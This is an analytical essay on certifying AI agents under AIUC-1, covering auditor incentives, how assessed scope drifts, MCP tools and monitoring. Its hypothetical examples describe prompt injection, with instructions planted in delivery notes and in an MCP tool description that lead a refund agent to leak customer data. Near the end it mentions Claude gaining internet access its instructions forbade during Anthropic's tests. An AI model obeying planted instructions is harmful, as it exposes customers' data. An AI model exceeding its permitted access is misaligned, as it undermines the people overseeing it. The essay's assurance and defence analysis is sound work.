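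Suppliers now have several auditors to choose from. Schellman (2026) became the first in February, BSI offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November. Zeltser worries that auditors who compete for repeat business will examine evidence less closely. AIUC-1 limits this risk by keeping the technical tests with AIUC, so a supplier can't choose an easier tester. A lenient auditor could still do harm where the evidence is mainly documents.

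The arrangement moves much of the conflict of interest to AIUC. According to Schellman, AIUC's team helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the result. Suppose AIUC recommends a filter for the courier's notes and the filter turns out to be weak. Its testers would work for the company that recommended it, and failing the agent would mean admitting that the advice was poor. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, forbids those bodies from offering consultancy on such systems. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and does not advise, but it doesn't issue the certificate.

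Some certified companies also helped to write the standard. UiPath (2026), which sells automation software, and Intercom, which sells the customer service agent Fin, describe themselves as founding technical contributors. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, contributed to the voice requirements. Lagonsin also lists the Cloud Security Alliance, which owns the registry that displays the certificates, as a contributor. Standards bodies routinely rely on industry experts, and it would be hard to write good rules for voice agents without anyone who builds them. But this overlap leaves fewer people in the scheme with a reason to ask for a requirement that current products would fail.

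### Credit ratings and insurance losses

The closest precedent Zeltser gives for AIUC-1 is credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. A strict agency could lose customers to a more generous one, and Zeltser notes that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under AIUC-1, the supplier also pays for the assessment and wants to pass, while the buyer relies on the result without having hired the assessor.

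The comparison isn't exact, because a supplier that wants an AIUC-1 certificate can't get one from another issuer. But it can choose a different scheme or none at all, and AIUC needs suppliers to sign up if its standard is to spread. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million, so it also has investors who expect growth.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents give the company a reason to be strict, whereas a rating agency didn't have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly collapsed. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports their plan for insurance policies that pay when an agent causes harm, such as by exposing personal data or misquoting tax information.

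The strength of this reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an intermediary that designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Beazley is reportedly one such insurer. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may earn more if claims stay low.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy costs $200,000 and AIUC earns a $30,000 commission, plus a $10,000 bonus if there are no large claims. If the agent then causes a $2 million loss, the insurer pays all of it and AIUC misses its bonus, which is 0.5% of the loss. AIUC would also risk its relationship with the insurer, which could matter much more than the bonus, but probably only after several bad claims.

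Insurance also holds a certifier accountable only for harm that a policy covers. No claim follows if a certified agent is uninsured, or if customers never trace a leak back to it. Even for covered losses, an insurer can protect itself by raising prices or adding exclusions instead of asking the certifier to fail more agents.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares the model to car safety, where independent bodies rather than carmakers run the crash tests. US car insurers fund a crash-testing institute that generally buys the cars it tests, so the carmaker is not its customer. AIUC-1 lacks this separation, because companies pay for their certificates. AIUC has an incentive to avoid claims, but on these reported terms it looks too weak to offset the incentive to please those companies. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing its share of the losses and comparing claims on certified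 and uncertified agents.

AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's library of attacks has nothing like the line planted in the courier's notes, every certified agent could pass with the same weakness.

### When companies pick their own auditors

SOC 2 is an older example of a scheme in which suppliers choose their auditors. The auditors are licensed independent accountants, as Umesh (2026) notes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, but Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. This is one practitioner's judgement and doesn't show how many SOC 2 reports are poor, but it suggests that licensing auditors isn't enough to remove the pressure created when suppliers choose them.

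The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

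If anything, the result is more worrying for agents, because they have no single measurement like a chimney's emissions, so an auditor's leniency would be harder to detect. AIUC could copy the remedy at little cost by assigning auditors itself, collecting a standard fee and having a second firm repeat a sample of the work, including some of AIUC's own tests.

The AICPA is weighing how private equity and technology affect auditors' independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). It has also proposed new criteria for how a company must describe its system in a SOC 2 report (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The company's description sets one of the two boundaries in the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering.

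### What certified companies say in public

UiPath's announcement is among the more specific. It names three products (Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot) and reports testing across more than 2,000 risk scenarios, but it doesn't list the tools, model versions or data connections the testers used. Since UiPath's customers build their own agents with its software, a buyer can't tell from the product name "Agents" how much of a customer's agent the certificate covers.

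Intercom's announcement names Fin but describes the certificate as validating "Intercom's AI systems", which could include other products. The *AIUC-1 Certification* page on Fin's website is more precise, explaining that certification is usually limited to specific products and telling buyers to ask for the report, "not just the badge".

The coding tool Cursor added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page in August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. The page attributes the certificate to Cursor as a whole and offers certificates and reports on request. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the finance software company BlackLine likewise presents itself as a certified "platform", which can contain many agents.

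ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. That number is hard to interpret without a pass rate, since a 1% failure rate would mean about 58 attacks worked. ElevenLabs is clearer about the line between its platform and its customers' agents. Companies that build on the platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met and then certify their own agents. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent this way in four weeks. If 75% means 38 of the 51 requirements, the customer still has to meet 13, and an insecure connection to its own database could easily fall under one of those.

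The public registry doesn't fill these gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) says that AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product" but doesn't say which one, and neither does the Alliance's *Listings for Eleven Labs Inc* (2025). The UiPath entry, from February 2026, and the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), from July 2025, both give the standard as "AIUC-1 v1.0". AIUC revised the standard between those dates, so a buyer can't tell from the label which requirements applied.

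A buyer can usually learn from public material that a company holds a certificate, and sometimes which product it covers. The full report should add the exact scope, the version of the standard, the test results and the evidence for each control. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest.

AIUC told the FSB that any assurance framework should be transparent about its scope, testing methods, findings, limitations and conflicts of interest. The public statements of the companies it has certified fall well short of that. Suppliers have good reason to keep some findings private, such as an attack that still works, but a list of the certified agent's tools, data sources and optional controls would reveal much less. AIUC could require every company to publish such a list as a condition of using the badge.

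### Other people who could draw it

Legislators are better placed to decide which systems must be assessed than which parts of those systems. They can set a boundary that suppliers can't opt out of, although the EU AI Act doesn't cover the refund agent. But a law that listed tools and permissions would soon be out of date.

An independently accredited certification body could enforce the boundary without drawing it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. iTeh's summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), lists rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, financing and auditors' technical competence. BSI argues that these rules give companies auditors with standardised skills and sufficient rigour. BSI also sells such audits, but outside oversight would answer one of Zeltser's complaints, that AIUC-1's authority as a standard comes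 from AIUC alone.

BSI and Schellman both have outside accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but their accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC. Buyers should therefore ask who accredited a certifier and for which standard. ISO (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can also form part of schemes for certifying AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, which might give an agent scheme a way to seek outside accreditation. An outside accreditor could object if a certifier kept accepting misleading scopes, but suppliers would still have discretion, since companies write their own scope under ISO/IEC 42001 too.

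The buyer knows best how the agent will work in practice. A shop that raises the refund ceiling to $1,000 can ask for an assessment with that ceiling. A bank can insist on such an assessment and pay for it, but a small shop probably can't unless it shares the cost with others through pooled assurance. But buyers tend to care most about their own losses, so a shop may be content with a boundary that covers payments and leaves out its customers' privacy.

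Neely makes the case for insurers, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because a price and a list of exclusions discipline companies faster than a governance framework does. An insurer that covers bad refunds has a financial reason to ask about the cap, the hourly rate and the detection time. But the policy determines where the insurer draws the boundary. If the policy excludes data leaks, the insurer has no financial reason to look at the email tool, and if it pays at most €50,000, the insurer does not bear losses above that amount.

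The supplier has to disclose what the agent contains, so none of these four can replace it entirely. It would be most practical for the scheme to set a minimum boundary, the assessor to confirm it from the live system and the buyer to add its own changes. For uses that could seriously harm outsiders, the law should determine whether an assessment happens.

### What the assessor knows and can see

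To confirm a boundary, an assessor needs the skill to recognise a missing part and the access to find it. The UK government addressed both needs in DSIT's 2025 roadmap. The government counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

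The roadmap lists quality, skills and access to information among the obstacles these firms face. It proposes a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and to work out what information they need from the companies they assess. The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so later steps may depend on its successor's priorities.

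Skills and ethics help only if the assessor can see the system. A skilled assessor who receives a diagram of the refund agent, a test account and three days will assess what the diagram shows. If the live agent has a second payment tool missing from the diagram, the assessor needs the production permissions and the tool-call records to find it. Suppliers may resist over security and confidentiality, but a read-only login under a confidentiality agreement would meet many of those concerns. For agents, the consortium could start by specifying that login and those records as the minimum an assessor should receive.

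## How long an assessed scope stays valid

An assessor with a read-only login sees the refund agent as it is that week. The shop, or any company that supplies part of the agent, may have changed it by the following Monday.

### Leaving the scope without new code

An agent can leave its assessed scope without anyone at the shop writing a line of code:

- The model provider replaces the version the assessor tested, and the new one treats scratches as breakages.
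- An administrator connects the agent to a second email service.
- Someone widens the agent's login so that it can open every order.
- A supplier's update switches on memory, and the agent starts keeping notes about customers.
- A manager raises the refund ceiling from €100 to €250.
- The shop adds a translation agent from another supplier, which then reads every foreign complaint.

The manager's change takes seconds and raises the most the shop can lose from €24,000 to €60,000, assuming the refund rate and detection time stay the same.

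An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody changes its settings. Schellman notes that behaviour depends on context, the available tools and what other systems return, and concludes that static risk assessments are insufficient. Schellman sells periodic audits, which makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

### What one connector does to a control

When the assessor examined the agent in the second email service, the agent could send email through one function, which accepted only the message text. Ordinary code filled in the address from the order. Testers planted 200 instructions in delivery notes to email customer details to a stranger. All 200 failed because the agent could not choose an address, and the report correctly recorded no leaks.

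In May the shop wants the agent to send return labels as attachments, which the old function can't do. An administrator connects the shop's newsletter service by pasting a key into a settings page. The service's "send" function accepts any address. The next planted instruction reaches the model as before, but the model can now look up the order and send the customer's details to the thief's address through the newsletter service. The address check still works on the old function, but it doesn't stop this message because the newsletter service bypasses that function.

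The connector has therefore invalidated the check on outgoing email and the 200 test results. The model couldn't pick the address in those tests, so nobody knows how it would have responded if it could. The refund ceiling is unaffected because the connector doesn't touch the payment code.

The shop's own change process might not catch this. Under requirement E004 of AIUC-1, a company defines which changes need formal approval and names someone to approve each. Examples in the July text include the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, adding or removing guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% move in evaluation results. The examples don't include new tools, wider credentials, memory or spending limits, and the newsletter service could leave every evaluation score unchanged.

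AIUC-1 requires internal testing before deployment for changes that need formal review or approval. If a company's list of those changes leaves out connectors, a new connector can go live untested. The company can add connectors to the list, and if it hasn't, an auditor should ask why.

### AIUC's list of material changes

AIUC gave the FSB a much fuller list of triggers than its own standard contains. The submission defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" a use's materiality or risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. A change can therefore count as material without proof that it altered any of these. The table gives AIUC's ten groups of triggers, with an invented example of each.

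| What changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model, version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The provider retires the tested version |
| Prompts, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | The prompt now favours loyal customers |
| Data sources, rights, sensitivity or the mix of live data | Complaints start to arrive in Polish |
| Tools, connected systems, code execution or outside communications | The newsletter service |
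| Identities, credentials, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The ceiling rises to €250 |
| Memory, autonomy, planning horizon, delegation or work with other agents | The agent keeps notes on customers |
| Monitoring, logging, incident response, recovery or human oversight | Staff check refunds weekly instead of daily |
| Hosting, environment, supply chain or a critical third party | The shop changes payment companies |
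| Scale, geography, customers, business line or intended use | The agent takes on a sister shop's refunds |
| Threats, incidents, performance or a newly identified capability | Researchers publish an attack that works on the model |

Two of these examples don't change the agent. If staff switch to checking refunds weekly, a fault can continue for days longer, and a newly published attack makes last month's tests less informative. A scheme that tracks only software changes would miss both.

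The list is so broad that it covers almost any edit, even a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt. The definition of a material change therefore has to separate out the edits that matter. Under AIUC's proposal the institution applies that definition, which may in practice mean that the team that wants a change decides whether it is material. It would be safer to treat some changes as material automatically. A new tool, a wider permission and a higher limit are good candidates, because each plainly adds to what the agent can do and an assessor can see each one in the settings.

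Once a change counts as material, AIUC wants the institution to trace it to the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals it affects. A targeted reassessment covers only those. For the newsletter service, that would mean redrawing the boundary, adding an address check to the new function, repeating the tests of planted instructions and getting the responsible manager's approval. The assessor could skip the refund ceiling and the chat notice.

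AIUC generally prefers a partial reassessment to a full one "where the unaffected boundary can be demonstrated". A full AIUC-1 assessment takes about four to eight weeks, so a company that changed its agent every month and repeated the full assessment each time would spend at least 48 weeks of the year being assessed.

The condition is easy to meet for a spending limit but hard for a new model, because every test of the agent's behaviour depended on the old one. A new version that reads complaints better may be worse at ignoring planted instructions. Limits in ordinary code still apply when the provider changes the model, so a shop that relies on them has less to retest.

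If a change takes the system outside its operating envelope, AIUC wants the institution to reconsider the deployment decision and the assurance conclusion before using the system more widely. Suppose the envelope lets the agent email only the customer named on the order. The agent is outside that envelope as soon as it can use the newsletter service, so the shop should disconnect the service until someone has approved a new envelope.

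### Certificates, surveillance and substantial modification

According to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the company has technical tests at least every three months. An accredited external auditor also reassesses the controls each year. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so it won't show the result of the latest quarterly test.

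Fin's wording makes a certificate's validity depend on the agent being tested, but not on it passing. Under the July text, companies assign an owner and a deadline to each weakness that adversarial testing finds, and they choose how long the deadline is. A certificate could presumably stay valid while a serious weakness remains unfixed. None of the 51 requirements obliges a company to tell AIUC or its auditor about a material change, although the certification contract may.

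ISO/IEC 42001 works on a slower cycle. *Lesson 5.5* of startiso's online course on the standard describes a three-year certificate, with surveillance audits typically 9 to 12 and 21 to 24 months after certification and a recertification audit before it expires. A surveillance audit checks whether the management system still works.

Between audits, the company does most of the work. Sprinto's *Maintaining an ISO 42001-compliant AIMS* advises reassessing risk periodically and whenever models, training data, uses or deployment environments change significantly. Certification bodies also ask companies to report some changes. Amtivo's terms, for example, list changes to ownership, sites, staffing and the scope of the certificate, and other changes to the management system and its processes. These terms cover management systems in general, and a new connector on one agent doesn't obviously fit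 any of these categories. A certification body can also suspend a certificate. Under TUV USA's *P008 Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification rev. 13*, keeping a quality-management certificate active depends on evidence that the client is maintaining its system, which TUV USA checks through regular audits.

If the refund agent's supplier earned both certificates in January and added the newsletter service in May, the next AIUC-1 test would be due by July. The first ISO surveillance audit would normally take place between October and the following January, and the auditor might not sample the refund agent.

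The EU AI Act's starting point for reassessment is a change to the system rather than a set date. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose the provider assessed.

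A loan scoring tool, unlike the refund agent, is high-risk. If it keeps learning after release, its provider can describe the expected changes in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the tool compliant. Learning within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the provider later makes an unplanned addition of applicants' card purchases to the data, and the tool becomes less accurate for some groups, it probably needs a new assessment. A bank that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

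The allowance for planned changes is sensible because it avoids a new assessment for every update. But it also encourages providers to write broad plans, so an assessor should be wary of a plan that allows for "additional data sources" without naming them.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the result lasts | 12 months | Three years | No fixed term if the provider assesses itself, and at most four or five years for a notified body's certificate |
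| Scheduled checks | Technical tests at least every three months | Two surveillance audits | The provider's own monitoring after sale |
| Effect of an important change | Approval and internal testing, if the company has listed that kind of change | A new risk assessment by the company | A new conformity assessment, if the modification is substantial |

For most uses listed in the Act, the provider decides whether its own change was substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. The Act has the strictest rule of the three for when a new assessment is required, but for these systems no outsider routinely checks whether providers follow it. AIUC-1 has a weaker rule but uses an outside tester four times a year.

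AIUC-1 bases the scope of its tool-call tests on the company's risk taxonomy, so a tester who repeats them may miss a connector added since the taxonomy was last updated. For example, a tester who works from January's list in July will attack the old email function again and report that it resisted the attack. Testers should read the current list of tools from the live system before they start.

### Tools discovered while the agent runs

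An administrator has to connect the newsletter service, but with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent can gain a tool without anyone at the shop doing anything.

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium within the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the software passes these to the model. The server's operator can add a tool overnight, and it may become available to the agent the next time the software requests the list.

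Suppose the courier runs an MCP server with one tool, which looks up deliveries. In June the courier adds another that redirects parcels. The shop's list of approved servers hasn't changed, but its agent can now send a customer's parcel to a different address.

AIUC-1's release of April 15, 2026 dealt with this kind of connection. CraftedTrust, which runs a registry of MCP servers, reports in its explainer *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* that AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. The release made monitoring of third parties' access mandatory, which CraftedTrust links to the fact that MCP servers and other companies' agents can appear at run time. Some of the other changes are supplemental in the July text, so a certified company may have skipped them.

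| What the April release covered | Status in the July text |
|---|---|
| Connecting only to approved MCP servers | Core |
| Authentication and encryption for connections to models, MCP servers and other agents | Core |
| Authorising, validating and logging MCP tool calls | Core |
| Logging third parties' access | Core |
| Containing MCP servers at run time | Supplemental |
| Verifiable identities and narrow permissions for agents | Supplemental |

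The July text mentions restricting calls to approved functions as well as approved servers. These controls block the courier's new redirect tool if the shop approved only the delivery lookup function, but not if it approved the whole server.

A changed description is harder to catch. The courier, or someone who has broken into its server, could add a line to the lookup tool's description telling the model to include the customer's phone number in every request, and the tool would still pass a check of its name. The shop could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the description at approval and refuse to use the tool if the fingerprint changes. AIUC-1 makes monitoring tool definitions supplemental, which seems too lenient for any agent that uses another company's server. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal that the courier had started selling the addresses it receives, because that change is in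 the server's code.

The Agentic AI Foundation says that the July 2026 version of MCP lets an organisation's identity provider, the system that manages its staff logins, decide centrally which MCP servers people may use. The new version also requires software to check which login service issued a response. This prevents attacks in which a hostile service gets mixed up with a genuine one. Both changes make it harder for an employee or an attacker to attach an unknown server, but neither limits what an approved server may offer later.

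### NIST's work on identity and overlays

Recent posts from NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative deal with how organisations identify agents. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The series covers identity (which agent is acting), authentication (how it proves this) and authorisation (what it may do). These are blog posts, so an assessor can't certify anyone against them.

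Giving an agent its own identity helps track changes in its scope because permissions are tied to that agent. If the refund agent has its own login and someone gives it the right to open every order, the login's record shows who granted that right and when. But the login stays the same when the shop changes the model, the prompt or the memory, so an authenticated agent can be running a configuration very different from the one assessed. A company could close part of this gap by releasing the payment credential only when the running configuration matches the approved one.

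NIST's other relevant project is a set of security overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. An August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. The catalogue already contains controls for keeping an approved baseline configuration, listing a system's components and analysing a change's effects before making it. An agent overlay would be most useful here if it stated that prompts, tool descriptions, memory settings and spending limits belong in the baseline. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, so the overlays could extend a process they know. The overlays would still be guidance on controls and would not specify how long an outside certificate remains valid.

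### Monitoring between assessments

Continuous monitoring can find a change within minutes, while a quarterly test may come up to three months later, or about 45 days later on average if changes happen at random times. Different forms of monitoring catch different things, though. For example, a company can compare the agent's settings with the approved ones every night, or it can watch what the agent does.

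| Change | Nightly comparison of settings | Monitoring of actions | Quarterly outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New connector | Yes | Once the agent uses it | If the tester updates the list of tools |
| Wider login | If the comparison includes permissions | Once the agent uses the new rights | If the tester tries them |
| New model under the same name | No | If the agent's actions visibly change | If it does worse on the chosen tests |
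| Approver who stops reading | No | Perhaps, from very fast approvals | If the tester plants bad requests |
| Newly published attack | No | If it resembles known attacks | If the tester adds it |

Comparing settings each night takes little effort, because software can do it and usually finds nothing to report. The software needs an exact record of what the assessor approved. AIUC proposes a record that includes the configuration, the envelope, the version of the criteria, open findings and a status such as "restricted", "suspended" or "due for reassessment". AIUC treats machine-readable formats as optional, but they should be standard for agents that change every week, because comparing a scoping document with forty live agents by hand each night is impractical.

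Watching actions costs more than periodic assessment, mostly because of the staff time it takes. If a company's forty agents each raise five alerts a day and each alert takes ten minutes, staff spend about 33 hours a day on them, the work of four people. Tired staff will start to dismiss alerts, much as users approve permission prompts without reading them. Periodic assessment has a more predictable cost, and an outside assessor may question a setting that the company's staff approved months ago and no longer notice.

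There is little direct evidence on how well either method catches a change in scope. AIUC's submission doesn't report how many quarterly tests have found an agent outside its certified boundary, though AIUC is well placed to collect that figure. The closest evidence comes from incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where Claude had internet access that its instructions ruled out. Anthropic's first search of the transcripts missed one of these incidents.

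The false homicide tip sat in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, longer than the average wait for a quarterly test, though a tester might never have found it. These cases come from one AI developer's internal testing, so they can't show how a shop's monitoring would perform. They suggest that a log is of limited use until someone searches all of it.

An assessor can measure how quickly a shop notices a change to its agent. With the shop's agreement, but without telling the staff who watch for changes, the assessor could connect a harmless dummy tool to the live agent and count the hours until someone asks about it. If the tool is still there at the next quarterly test, buyers should rely on the certificate only for the configuration the assessor last examined.
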